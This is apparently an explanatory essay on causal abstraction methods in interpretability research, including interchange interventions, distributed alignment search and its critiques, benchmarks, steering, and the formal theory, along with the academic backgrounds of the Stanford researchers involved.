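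They found those activations by brute force. For each variable, they listed dozens of candidate locations, mostly the vectors for the words in the phrase at every layer, and ran the complete test at each one. The test used 1,000 problems that the network had answered correctly, which gave a million possible swaps per location. They kept the location with the best score.

Geiger and colleagues linked two problems if swaps in both directions gave the right result, then looked for the largest group in which every problem was linked to every other. Within such a group, the algorithm is an exact abstraction of the network. A simple percentage of successful swaps, like the interchange intervention accuracy used later, would not guarantee this. They also required at least one swap in the group that should change the answer, since a location that has no effect would otherwise pass easily.

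| Variable: relation between the two sentences' … | Largest group, BERT | Largest group, LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Object noun phrases | 38.3% | 0.7% |
| Negations | 21.4% | 0.7% |
| Object adjectives | 14.1% | 0.9% |
| Subject quantifiers | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Subject noun phrases | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| Subject nouns | 5.5% | 1.2% |

The largest group, 383 of 1,000 problems, came from the fourth layer of BERT, in the vector for the first sentence's object adjective. On those problems, BERT appears to compare the two object noun phrases there and use the result later. We don't know what it does on the other 617, and the groups for most other variables are much smaller.

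Geiger and colleagues tried 22 variations on the best hypothesis, adding a word to the phrase or removing one or two, and all of them scored lower. Removing both adjectives cut the score to 8.8%, but adding the first sentence's subject noun, which does not belong in an object noun phrase, only reduced it to 37.2%. The test therefore distinguished the proposed variable from some rivals much better than from others. Requiring only one answer-changing swap is also lenient, because most of the swaps in a large group could be ones that should have no effect.

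Still, swaps were far more selective than probes, which again found the relation in nearly every location. The 2021 paper uses a tiny network to show how a probe can mislead. The network receives three numbers, i, j and k. One neuron holds i + j, a second holds i + j + k and a third holds k, but the output copies only the second. A probe for i + j succeeds perfectly on the first neuron, even though that neuron has no effect on the output.

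Later work has removed several of these experiments' limits. Distributed alignment search replaced the brute-force comparison of whole vectors with a learned search for directions within them. Pîslar and colleagues combined algorithms to account for networks that may treat different inputs differently. Researchers have also moved on to much larger language models. In *Causal abstraction for faithful, human-interpretable model explanations*, Potts (2023) reported that the best models of the time often solved hard tasks in interpretable, partly symbolic ways. He added that the field was far from offering even narrow guarantees of safety.

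### Training a network to match the algorithm

If a network only partly matches an algorithm, we can change the algorithm or change the network. Interchange intervention training changes the network. The researcher picks an algorithm, decides in advance which activations L should carry each variable V, and runs the same swap on both. The algorithm's output then serves as the correct answer for the network:

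$$\text{total loss} = \sum_{b,\,s} \text{Loss}\big(\text{algorithm on } b \text{ with } V \text{ from } s,\;\; \text{network on } b \text{ with } L \text{ from } s\big)$$

The base input is b, the source input is s, and the loss measures how far apart the two outputs are. Ordinary training methods can reduce the loss because the swap is part of the calculation, and the corrections pass back through the runs on both b and s. If the loss reaches zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network.

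*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* includes an example small enough to check by hand. A network should return "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two neurons,

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2$$

and returns "true" if they add up to more than 1. This gives the right answer on all four possible inputs. The algorithm stores x₁ in one variable and x₂ in another, and the hypothesis is that h₁ and h₂ carry them.

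With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping h₁ gives the algorithm a 1 in both variables, so it returns "true". In the network, h₁ is 0.45 and h₂ is 0.5, which add up to only 0.95, so it returns "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25%. A single training step on one failed swap fixes all six without changing any of the network's ordinary answers.

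A larger test used grids of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the others is the answer, with 0 to 3 indicating the top-right digit, 4 to 6 the bottom-left, and 7 to 9 the bottom-right. The training set left certain digits out of each answer position. For instance, a 1, 2 or 3 never appeared in the top right. With standard training, an image-recognition network scored 99.1% on the training problems and 0% on test problems that used the missing combinations. Interchange intervention training raised the test score to 93.9% and interchange intervention accuracy on the test set from 20.6% to 94.9%.

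Most of the improvement probably came from exposing the network to digits in unfamiliar corners, rather than from building in the right structure. The method only worked when the researchers also copied activations from one corner of the grid to another, which taught the network that a digit is the same wherever it appears. Without those swaps, the test score was 0.09%. Cutting and pasting the images themselves, with no intervention inside the network, achieved 90.9%.

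The case for intervening inside the network is stronger on the natural logic problems. Extra training data made BERT's answers perfect but left its interchange intervention accuracy very low, while the new method brought both close to 100%. The swaps are therefore more useful to someone who wants to know how the network reaches its answers, since extra data is enough to make them correct. The method helped much less on a third task, following commands in a grid world. When the commands called for longer action sequences than those in training, it raised the score from 5.7% to only 10.2%.

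Researchers have since tried the technique in other areas, including medicine. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses it to predict glucose in patients with type 1 diabetes. As *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out, the researcher still has to supply the algorithm, as in 2022. That is easy if the task is to follow a pointer, but much harder if nobody knows how the task could be done.

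### How the three men trained, and what each discipline supplied

Icard is the clearest case of formal training in logic. An undated page from Amsterdam's Institute for Logic, Language and Computation, *Thomas Icard III*, lists him in its Master of Logic programme from 2006 to 2008. According to an undated Stanford Law School speaker biography, *Thomas Icard*, he is the C. I. Lewis Professor of Philosophy at Stanford, has a courtesy appointment in computer science, and directs Stanford's Suppes Center for Logic and Philosophy of Science. He previously held fellowships at Carnegie Mellon and Caltech.

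On an undated fellowship page at Amsterdam's Institute for Advanced Study, he describes the logic of causation as one of his major projects and says he is especially excited about learning causal abstractions of deep learning models.

Potts is a linguist. He took his doctorate at the University of California, Santa Cruz, in 2003 and then held faculty posts at UMass Amherst and Stanford (UCSC, 2015). His CV, *Christopher Potts*, dated November 8, 2025, lists him as professor of linguistics and, by courtesy, of computer science (Potts, 2025). The publications it lists range from English grammar to search engines, and causal abstraction is only one of their topics. He and Icard both hold general professorships, so neither post obviously counts as a paid post in the field.

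Geiger earned a bachelor's in symbolic systems and a master's in computer science from Stanford in June 2019, and a doctorate in linguistics there in December 2023. Stanford University's *Christopher Potts +> Group* lists Potts as his main adviser and Icard as co-chair. Geiger (2023), in *Uncovering and inducing interpretable causal structure in deep learning models*, divides the subject into an analysis mode, for testing whether an algorithm describes a network, and a training mode, for making the network fit the algorithm.

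He is another borderline case in a count of formally trained researchers. Neither of his graduate degrees qualifies him, but his dissertation does, because it is about a theory of causation and a philosopher co-supervised it.

The papers don't record which author contributed what, but we can trace most steps to a discipline. The candidate algorithms came from logic. Icard had published on the logic of monotonicity, including a proof that one set of its rules is complete, and had also worked out how to read a program as a causal model. Linguists knew which sentences would test the rules and how to change one noun without producing nonsense. The definition of a match came from causal inference, through the work of Beckers and Halpern. The rest required computer science, from training BERT to running millions of swaps and turning the swap into a training method.

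Geiger had studied on both sides of that divide before he started his doctorate. A philosopher without his programming experience could have proposed the hypotheses but would have needed a collaborator to test them. Even Geiger had help testing them, since he shared first authorship with Lu on the 2021 paper and with Lu and Zhengxuan Wu in 2022.

Technology companies funded some of this research, whereas Beckers and Halpern acknowledged no funding from such companies. Geiger's CV lists a 2019–2020 Facebook research grant for work on fair tests of language understanding, with Geiger as principal investigator and Potts as co-investigator. The 2021 paper acknowledges grants from Facebook and Google. By the time Geiger finished his doctorate, he was running a research group on a philanthropic grant.

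## Distributed alignment search and the people who built it

When Geiger and his co-authors tested BERT in 2020 and 2021, they swapped whole vectors and compared candidate locations one at a time. The search was slow and worked best when a variable had its own block of activations, which it often doesn't. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to address both problems. DAS learns directions that can each span many neurons.

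### Rotate, swap, rotate back

Suppose a network stores two variables, A and B, each either 0 or 1, in two neurons:

$$h_1 = \frac{A+B}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{A-B}{\sqrt2}$$

The network then outputs A + 2B. The base input has A = 1 and B = 0, and the source input has A = 0 and B = 1. If we replace A alone with its value from the source, both variables are 0, so the algorithm returns 0. Swapping a neuron doesn't achieve this in the network, but swapping a rotated coordinate does:

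| What we swap | h₁ | h₂ | What the neurons now encode | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 | 0.71 | A = 1, B = 0 | 1 |
| h₁ | 0.71 | 0.71 | A = 1, B = 0 | 1 |
| h₂ | 0.71 | −0.71 | A = 0, B = 1 | 2 |
| A, after rotating | 0 | 0 | A = 0, B = 0 | 0 |

Swapping h₁ does nothing, because h₁ is the same in both runs. Swapping h₂ replaces B as well as A. To separate them, we describe the same two activations with new coordinates:

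$$y_1 = \frac{h_1+h_2}{\sqrt2} = A, \qquad y_2 = \frac{h_1-h_2}{\sqrt2} = B$$

This turns the h₁ and h₂ axes by 45 degrees (and flips one of them, which makes no difference here). In the new coordinates, the base is (1, 0) and the source is (0, 1). Copying y₁ from the source into the base gives (0, 0). Rotating back gives h₁ = h₂ = 0, so the network returns 0, the correct output.

In a real network, nobody knows the right rotation in advance. DAS starts with a random one and repeats these steps over many pairs of inputs:

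1. Run the network on the base and the source, and rotate both sets of activations with a matrix R.
2. Copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base.
3. Rotate back, and let the network finish its calculation.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and compare the two outputs.
5. Adjust R by gradient descent, which means changing each of its entries slightly in whichever direction reduces the error.

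Only R changes during training, while the network and the algorithm stay fixed. The loss is the same as in interchange intervention training, but here researchers use it to find a structure in the network instead of putting one there.

In the two-neuron example, we only need to learn the angle φ between the direction we are trying and the direction of A. The error, measured as the squared difference between the outputs and averaged over all 16 pairs of inputs, is 2.5 sin²φ. Swapping either neuron means φ = 45°, which gives an error of 1.25. From there the error falls smoothly to zero as the direction turns towards A, so gradient descent will find that direction.

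A single pair of inputs isn't enough to identify the right direction. On the pair in the table, swapping along a direction 26.6 degrees from h₁ also gives the right output, 0, but only because it sets A to 0.4 and B to −0.2, which cancel out in A + 2B. Gradient descent starting from h₁ would reach this wrong direction before the right one. A second pair, with A = B = 0 in the base and A = B = 1 in the source, rules out this direction because the output should be 1 and it gives 2.

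### The first experiments and the step to Alpaca

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a puzzle that psychologists use to study reasoning about relations. A small network receives four objects and has to output "true" if the first two and the last two are both matching pairs or both non-matching pairs, and "false" otherwise. Both "A, A, B, B" and "A, B, C, D" are "true", while "A, B, C, C" is "false". The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results.

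With DAS, they found directions in the network's first layer that matched this algorithm on 100% of swaps. A brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60% at best. A rival algorithm, which stores the first object and does all the computation in the final step, scored about 50%, no better than chance.

Next they returned to BERT and the 2020 problems about nouns and negation. The earlier search had found exact matches only within small groups of problems. DAS gave a perfect match to an algorithm that stores whether the sentences contain "not" and whether one noun entails the other. They measured these scores on the same data they had used to learn the rotations and reported the best of three runs, so the scores don't show how well the matches would hold on new inputs.

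A follow-up test made the BERT result less impressive. Geiger and colleagues asked whether the directions for "this noun entails that one" actually held the two nouns separately. They learned a second rotation within those directions, and it split them into one part for each noun with up to 98% accuracy. BERT had apparently stored the two nouns but not yet computed the relation between them. The same method failed to split the small network's directions, so that network does seem to represent "these two match" directly. Both networks had scored 100% on the main test, so that score alone could not show whether a network stored the relation or only the information needed to compute it.

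Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which can't do the task. DAS could not raise the score above chance in small networks, but it could in very large ones, because there were so many random directions to choose from. They took these results as a sign that DAS can't create new behaviour out of random structure. The result for large networks seems to me as worrying as it is reassuring, since language models are very large.

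Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended DAS to Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. With plain DAS, the researcher has to guess how many directions a variable needs and rerun the search for each guess. Their new method, Boundless DAS, learns this number as well. It starts with a blurred cutoff between the coordinates to swap and those to leave alone, then gradually sharpens it. The rotation matrix at each location has about 16.8 million entries.

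They asked Alpaca to say "yes" if an amount of money lay between two prices and "no" otherwise, which it did correctly 85% of the time. They then compared four algorithms that would all solve the task:

| What the algorithm stores | Best accuracy under swaps | With a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower price | 90% | about 50% |
| That, and whether it is below the upper price | 86% | about 50% |
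| The midpoint of the two prices | 70% | about 60% |
| The two prices as a single range | 72% | about 60% |

The comparison suggests that Alpaca checks the amount against each price. Wu and colleagues then tested whether the directions worked in new settings. They learned a rotation with the prices fixed at $5.49 and $8.49, changed the prices to $2.51 and $5.51, and still got 95%. The directions for both checks also worked when irrelevant text came before the question and when the answers changed from "yes" and "no" to "True" and "False", with 83% in each case.

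These transfer tests are better evidence than the original scores. When Wu and colleagues ran the search on a LLaMA model with random weights, accuracy reached 69%, about the same as always giving the most common answer, but fell to 0% in every transfer test.

### Can the search find directions that the network doesn't use?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that a successful swap can be misleading even in a trained network. Their simplest example copies a number x to its output through three neurons:

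$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + h_3$$

Only h₃ contributes to the output. The first neuron varies with x but is "disconnected", because nothing later depends on it. The second is "dormant", meaning it could change the output but always stays at 0.

With a base input of x = 1 and a source input of x = 5, swapping h₃ changes the output to 5, as expected. If we leave h₃ alone and swap along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂, the neurons go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The swap has turned a difference in the disconnected neuron, h₁, into activity in the dormant one, h₂. Anyone who looked only at the output would conclude that the network stores x in h₁ and h₂.

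Makelov and colleagues expect this to be common in language models. Each layer of GPT-2 small contains a block of 3,072 neurons that feeds into only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in that block are disconnected and could form part of a misleading direction.

They looked for one with sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". GPT-2 keeps track of which name came first, but an earlier study had found that the neuron block in its ninth layer (layer 8, counting from 0) contributes almost nothing to this. With DAS, Makelov and colleagues still found a direction in that block that seemed to carry the order of the names. They measured how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, where anything over 100% means that it now prefers the wrong one on average:

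| Where they swapped | Reduction in preference | After removing the disconnected part | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS direction in the neuron block | 46.7% | 13.5% | 4.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 127.5% | 74.8% |

The residual stream is the running total that every layer reads from and adds to. The direction DAS found there still worked without its disconnected part, and Makelov and colleagues accept it as a real success for DAS. The direction in the neuron block lost most of its effect when its disconnected part was removed. Swapping the whole block had a slight opposite effect, which also suggests that the block wasn't carrying this information in normal use.

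Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, rejected the word "illusion". They first applied the test to the good direction in the toy network. When they removed the disconnected part of h₃, the swap raised the output from 1 to only 1.8, not 5, so the one neuron the network uses to compute its output would fail the test.

The result of 1.8 assumes that we don't rescale the shorter vector left after removing part of a direction. Makelov and colleagues swap along the whole line on which the vector lies, which is equivalent to rescaling it to length 1. The output is then 5, and h₃ passes. But the misleading direction passes too, because the toy network has a single output and so only one line of activations can affect it. With or without rescaling, the test can't separate the good direction from the misleading one in this network.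 Makelov and colleagues had warned that the distinction is artificial here, since a rotation of the three neurons exchanges the two directions. They argue that such a rotation in a real model would mean mixing activations from separate components.

The Stanford group's second objection was that flipping 4.2% of answers should have been read as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this, arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one of them can matter without being able to flip it alone. Wu and colleagues replied that the measure Makelov and colleagues used can exaggerate effects, because a fall in the model's confidence from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as a reduction of about half. That is true, but GPT-2 typically gave the right name about 33 times the probability of the wrong one. Halving that preference on the measure's logarithmic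 scale reduces the ratio to roughly 6 to 1, a substantial change.

I find Wu and colleagues' objection to another of the experiments the most convincing. To study how models recall facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, Makelov and colleagues learned a separate direction from each pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce the source's answer, and many directions can do that, as the two-neuron example shows. Wu and colleagues say researchers should train DAS on many examples and test it on others.

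When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, they got about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the neuron block, almost the same as Makelov and colleagues. So the two groups agree on most of the facts, but they disagree about whether a direction that works only under intervention is misleading or reveals something about the network's geometry. I think it's fair to call such a direction misleading if the goal is to learn what the network normally does. The remedy is to test directions on new inputs and check whether the component matters when the network runs normally. These checks became more important after a later proof that unrestricted alignment maps can match any network to any algorithm.

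### How well it works now

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, set up a Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark that compares DAS with its rivals on the same tasks. One rival selects individual neurons. Another selects features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into many candidate features without using any hypothesis about what they mean. The simplest swaps the whole vector. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1 8B, as the average accuracy across layers with the best layer in brackets:

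| Variable | DAS | Neurons | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Letter of the right answer | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| Continent of a city | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| Country of a city | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
| Whether to carry a one in addition | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

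DAS has the best average in every row. Mueller and colleagues are not surprised, because it is the only method here that uses the proposed algorithm to build its directions. At each method's best layer, DAS still leads in every row except the one for the letter of the answer. There, even swapping the whole vector reaches 100%, probably because the vector already contains the finished answer by that layer.

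The clearest failure is carrying a one in addition. For example, the base 17 + 25 has a carry, from 7 + 5, and the source 30 + 47 has none. Replacing the base's carry with the source's should change the answer from 42 to 32. This intervention worked only somewhat more often than chance in Llama, and no more often than chance in Gemma, Google's model family. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may store it in a form that no rotation can isolate.

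*Arithmetic in the Wild* supports the idea that Llama adds in some other way. The researchers asked Llama-3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. Using DAS, they found the starting month and the number of months to add as separate variables just before a neuron block in layer 18. Just after the block, they could no longer isolate the starting month, but they could find the result with 100% accuracy. They traced the addition to 28 neurons in that block, about 0.2% of the total. These neurons fall into clusters that track the sum in repeating cycles of lengths such as 2, 5 and 10. Adding numbers in this form may not require an explicit carry, though nobody has yet shown that this is why the benchmark test fails.

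The same study also moved activations between tasks. Putting activations from "6 + 8" into a question about months made the model answer "February", the fourteenth month when counting past December. In the other direction, activations from the question about August made it answer 14 to an unrelated sum. It sometimes answered 114 instead, an error that appears across the tasks. These results are much harder to attribute to overfitting, because the researchers had learned the directions for each task separately. The swaps also showed where some mistakes come from, since the model had still computed the right sum in 63% of the questions about months that it got wrong.

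Jing Huang, Junyi Tao and colleagues used causal variables, in work presented at the ICML conference in 2025, to predict whether a language model's answer would be correct on inputs unlike those they had studied. One of their methods checks whether the model is still using the variables that normally lead to its answer, and another reads the values of those variables. Both predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs better than methods that did not account for what the activations do. This is closer to what a safety team would want than a high score on familiar problems, but it only works if somebody has already found the variables.

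Other researchers keep using DAS as a standard tool. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) applied it to how models choose pronouns, and *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) applied it to grammar in several languages. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) offers a way to diagnose and improve an imperfect match between a model and an algorithm.

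### From testing models to steering them

The Stanford group also turned the method into software and into a way of changing models. Their 2024 library pyvene lets researchers intervene on models written in PyTorch, the most common framework for neural networks. Representation finetuning (ReFT), also from 2024, still edits a few directions but doesn't use a source input. It keeps the model's original weights fixed and learns what to write into those directions so that the model behaves as the researcher wants.

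Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested how well such edits can steer a model towards a concept, for example by making it mention the Golden Gate Bridge. They used 500 concepts and two Gemma models. Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and these scores were combined so that failing on one ruined the total. DAS itself wasn't in the comparison, but two forms of ReFT were:

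| Method | Average steering score |
|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, which edits several directions | 0.741 |
| LoRA, a common way to fine-tune weights | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, which edits one direction | 0.543 |
| Adding the average difference between examples with and without the concept | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoders | 0.165 |

Prompting steered these models best. ReFT-r1 did better than the other methods that use a single direction, but its inventors also built the benchmark. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark was unfair to sparse autoencoders. When they used labelled examples to choose and name the autoencoder features, the features steered nearly as well as LoRA. Part of the autoencoders' poorer performance on the benchmark therefore came from how Wu and colleagues chose the features.

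### Wu, Arora and the training behind the scaling

Zhengxuan Wu, who shares first authorship with Geiger on both DAS papers, came to the subject from engineering. His CV, which is undated but runs into 2025, lists a bachelor's degree in aerospace engineering from Case Western Reserve in 2015 and a master's in computer science from the University of Pennsylvania in 2017. He then worked at the software company VMware until 2022, on a platform for managing data centres. In 2020, while still at VMware, he began a second master's degree in Stanford's symbolic systems programme, which combines computer science with philosophy, linguistics and psychology.

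He did his doctorate in computer science at Stanford from 2022 to 2026, with Christopher Manning and Potts as advisers. During the doctorate he interned at Amazon and Meta, and in 2025 he became a research fellow at Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that develops tools for understanding AI systems. On an undated homepage that lists his 2026 dissertation, Wu writes that he now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind.

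Aryaman Arora joined after the original DAS papers. He co-wrote the reply to Makelov and colleagues and worked on pyvene, ReFT and AxBench. His résumé, which runs to 2024, lists a double degree in computer science and linguistics from Georgetown, a research residency at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, and an internship on Apple's Siri. He began a computer science doctorate at Stanford in 2023 and names Potts and Dan Jurafsky as his advisers in *About*. According to an undated page from his third year, which would be 2025–26, he also works part-time at Transluce.

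Neither Wu nor Arora clearly meets the rule for formal training. Wu's symbolic systems degree probably included some logic or philosophy, but it isn't a degree in either, so counting it would stretch the rule. Arora has an undergraduate degree in linguistics.

The scaling work seems to have mostly needed linear algebra, machine learning and a lot of programming. A rotation is basic linear algebra, and almost every neural network is trained with gradient descent. Wu and colleagues took the idea for their blurred cutoff from work on solving differential equations with neural networks. The algorithms they tested on Alpaca need only school arithmetic. The benchmark paper by Mueller and colleagues, one of the few to break down who did what, lists 13 of its 23 authors under coding and only one under conceptualization.

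The people who maintain the tools look for similar skills. In *Recruiting*, Arora asks prospective students for a little background in programming, mathematics for deep learning (linear algebra, probability and calculus) and linguistics. He doesn't list philosophy, logic or causal inference, although he suggests improving DAS as one possible project. He says that he can't pay students himself, but that Stanford students who do well might get course credit or an assistantship.

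Formal training mattered more in deciding what to look for and what a result would mean. DAS depends on a definition of abstraction from Beckers and Halpern. Icard, a logician, co-wrote both DAS papers and the reply to Makelov and colleagues. The test that distinguished a stored relation from two stored words addresses an old question in philosophy and cognitive science about what it takes to represent something. But these contributions came from a few people who worked closely with programmers. One logician among five authors was enough to extend DAS from small networks to Alpaca, and later users of the method could adopt its definitions unchanged.

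## The 2025 theory paper and the training of its eleven authors

When DAS appeared in 2023, the theory of causal abstraction did not cover it. Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstraction gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons, and no neuron can belong to two groups. In the two-neuron example, h₁ and h₂ each hold a mixture of A and B, so neither can be assigned to just one of them. Putting both neurons into one group would lose the distinction between A and B that DAS is supposed to find.

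Geiger and colleagues closed this gap in *Causal Abstraction*, which the Journal of Machine Learning Research published in May 2025, more than two years after they first submitted it. They introduced a more general kind of intervention, proved when it amounts to setting an ordinary variable, and redescribed many existing methods in these terms. They thank Beckers, one of the reviewers, for improving the paper. An Open Philanthropy grant supported the research.

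### From fixed values to edited rules

A hard intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value, such as setting S to 9. A soft intervention replaces the rule with a different rule. An *interventional*, the new kind, is a function that takes the old rule and returns a new one. The three-author 2023 version had only hard interventions.

In a small example from the paper, X is a digit and Y is true when X is above 5:

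| Intervention on Y | Rule for Y afterwards | Rule for Y if we intervene twice |
|---|---|---|
| Hard: make Y true | Always true | Always true |
| Soft: use the rule "X is at most 5" | True when X is at most 5 | True when X is at most 5 |
| Interventional: negate the current rule | True when X is at most 5 | True when X is above 5 |

The soft intervention and the interventional have the same effect the first time but different effects the second time, because only the interventional depends on the rule it replaces.

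DAS needs this dependence. Suppose we want to set A to some value a in the two-neuron network and leave B alone. No neuron stores B by itself, so we have to recover it from the values that h₁ and h₂ would otherwise have had, using B = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The new values are then

$$h_1' = \frac{a}{\sqrt2} + \frac{h_1-h_2}{2}, \qquad h_2' = \frac{a}{\sqrt2} - \frac{h_1-h_2}{2}$$

If A = 1 and B = 0 at the start, setting a = 0 makes both neurons 0, as rotating, swapping and rotating back did. A hard intervention on the two neurons would also fix B. A soft intervention could compute the right values from the network's inputs, but it would discard the old rules and so erase any earlier intervention on B.

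### When an edit counts as setting a variable

Interventionals are far too permissive to be useful as they stand. By rewriting every rule at once, an interventional can turn a causal model into any other model with the same variables, and nobody would call that setting one part of it. So Geiger and colleagues ask which collections of interventionals behave like hard interventions. They use the two laws described earlier, on order and on overriding. Writing x ∘ y for "first x, then y", these are

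$$x \circ y = y \circ x \;\text{ if } X \neq Y, \qquad x \circ y = y \;\text{ if } X = Y$$

A collection of operations is an *intervention algebra* if its members combine exactly as hard interventions on some set of variables do. Negating the current rule breaks the second law, because a second negation restores the original rule.

Changing single digits of a number obeys both laws. If a variable holds 472, setting the tens digit to 0 and then the hundreds digit to 9 gives 902, and so does the reverse order. Setting the tens digit to 0 and then to 5 is the same as setting it to 5. We can therefore treat each digit as a separate variable, although the model has only one variable for the whole number. The directions that DAS finds are supposed to be like these digits.

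The first main theorem is that any basic operations, sorted into classes, produce an intervention algebra if they satisfy the two laws: operations from different classes commute, and a later operation replaces an earlier one from the same class. The algebra's variables are the classes, and the values of each variable are the operations in that class.

The proof reduces each sequence of operations to a standard form. Given "A = 0, B = 1, A = 1", we delete any operation that a later one of the same class overrides, which leaves "B = 1, A = 1". We then sort the rest into a fixed order, which gives "A = 1, B = 1". Two sequences have the same effect exactly when they have the same standard form. This form lists only which variables we set and to what values, so it is a hard intervention. A second theorem extends the result to soft interventions on single variables.

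A third theorem connects the algebra to rotations. A *bijective translation* τ redescribes every state of a model in new variables without losing anything, so that we can always translate back. To set a new variable, we translate the state that the network would have had, overwrite the variable, and translate back. This is an interventional on the original network M. If I is that interventional and i is the corresponding hard intervention on the translated network τ(M), then

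$$\tau\big(\text{Solve}(M_{I})\big) = \text{Solve}\big(\tau(M)_{i}\big)$$

where "Solve" gives the states that satisfy all of a model's rules. It makes no difference whether we edit the network and then redescribe it, or redescribe it and then set a variable.

By this definition, a successful DAS result means exactly that the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the *rotated* network. All of Beckers and Halpern's results about groups of variables then apply, with rotated coordinates in place of neurons.

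The theorem doesn't help anyone find the right translation, and it doesn't require that translation to be a rotation. Many interpretability researchers accept the linear representation hypothesis, that networks store concepts along straight directions, which a rotation could isolate. Geiger and colleagues worry that building this into the theory would rule out real structure, and cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in onion-like layers that no rotation can separate. They would rather treat each proposed way of dividing up a network as a hypothesis to test. But the theorem holds for any invertible translation, however contrived, so it provides no way to distinguish a real feature of the network from something the researcher built into τ.

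### Simplifying in three steps

After the translation, which loses nothing, comes the abstraction, which throws detail away. Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment map of the constructive kind breaks down into three operations:

1. *Marginalizing* drops variables and links their causes directly to their effects.
2. *Merging variables* packs several variables into one, which holds all their values at once.
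3. *Merging values* treats different values of a variable as the same.

In the tiny network used earlier to explain constructive abstraction, we first drop q, which affects nothing. Then we merge a and b into one variable that holds a pair such as (4, 5). Finally, we merge all pairs with the same total, so (4, 5) and (9, 0) both become 9, leaving only S.

Philosophers had studied parts of this under other names. In Stephen Yablo's example, a bird is trained to peck at anything red. If it pecks at a crimson target, it is misleading to say that crimson caused the peck, because the bird would also have pecked at scarlet. "Red" is the better cause because it merges exactly the shades whose differences don't affect whether the bird pecks. Marginalizing relates to how far a causal claim holds up when background conditions change.

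The paper's own worked example is a network that finds the larger of two positive numbers. It uses the ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into 0:

$$Y_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad Y_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad Y_3 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad Z = \tfrac12(Y_1+Y_2+Y_3)$$

On the input (7, 3), the three steps go like this:

| Step | Intermediate values | Rule for the output |
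|---|---|---|
| Original network | Y₁ = 4, Y₂ = 0, Y₃ = 10 | ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃) = 7 |
| Drop Y₃ | Y₁ = 4, Y₂ = 0 | ½(Y₁ + Y₂ + x₁ + x₂) = 7 |
| Merge Y₁ and Y₂ into Y* | Y* = (4, 0) | The same = 7 |
| Keep only whether x₁ is at least x₂ | Y* = 1 | x₁ if Y* is 1, otherwise x₂ = 7 |

The last model is one that a person would write. It compares the numbers and returns the larger. Geiger and colleagues present it as a constructive abstraction of the network, but the abstraction fails under intervention. With (7, 3) as the base and (9, 1) as the source, swapping Y* changes the network's pair to (8, 0), so the network outputs ½(8 + 0 + 7 + 3) = 9. In the simple model, Y* is 1 in both runs, so the output is still 7 after the swap. The network uses the size of the difference, which the final merge discards. This is the cholesterol mistake again, and it is easy to miss because the network and the simple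 model agree on every ordinary input.

In the 2023 version, Geiger and colleagues allowed values to be merged only if they play the same role in the model, which would have ruled out this step. With that condition they proved a stronger result, that one model is a constructive abstraction of another if and only if the three operations can produce it from the other. The 2025 result is only that every alignment map breaks down into the three operations. Whether the simplified model then behaves like the network has to be checked separately.

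A longer example, bubble sort, shows how much detail the operations can remove. The algorithm sorts a list by repeatedly comparing neighbours and swapping those in the wrong order. Geiger and colleagues write it as a causal model with infinitely many variables, to handle lists of any length. Dropping the comparisons leaves a model of what each pass through the list achieves. Merging all the passes, and then keeping only the final value in each position, leaves a model that turns an unsorted list into a sorted one. Any program that sorts correctly matches this last model, whatever its method, so matching it doesn't show how a network sorts.

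### Patching and sparse autoencoders in the same terms

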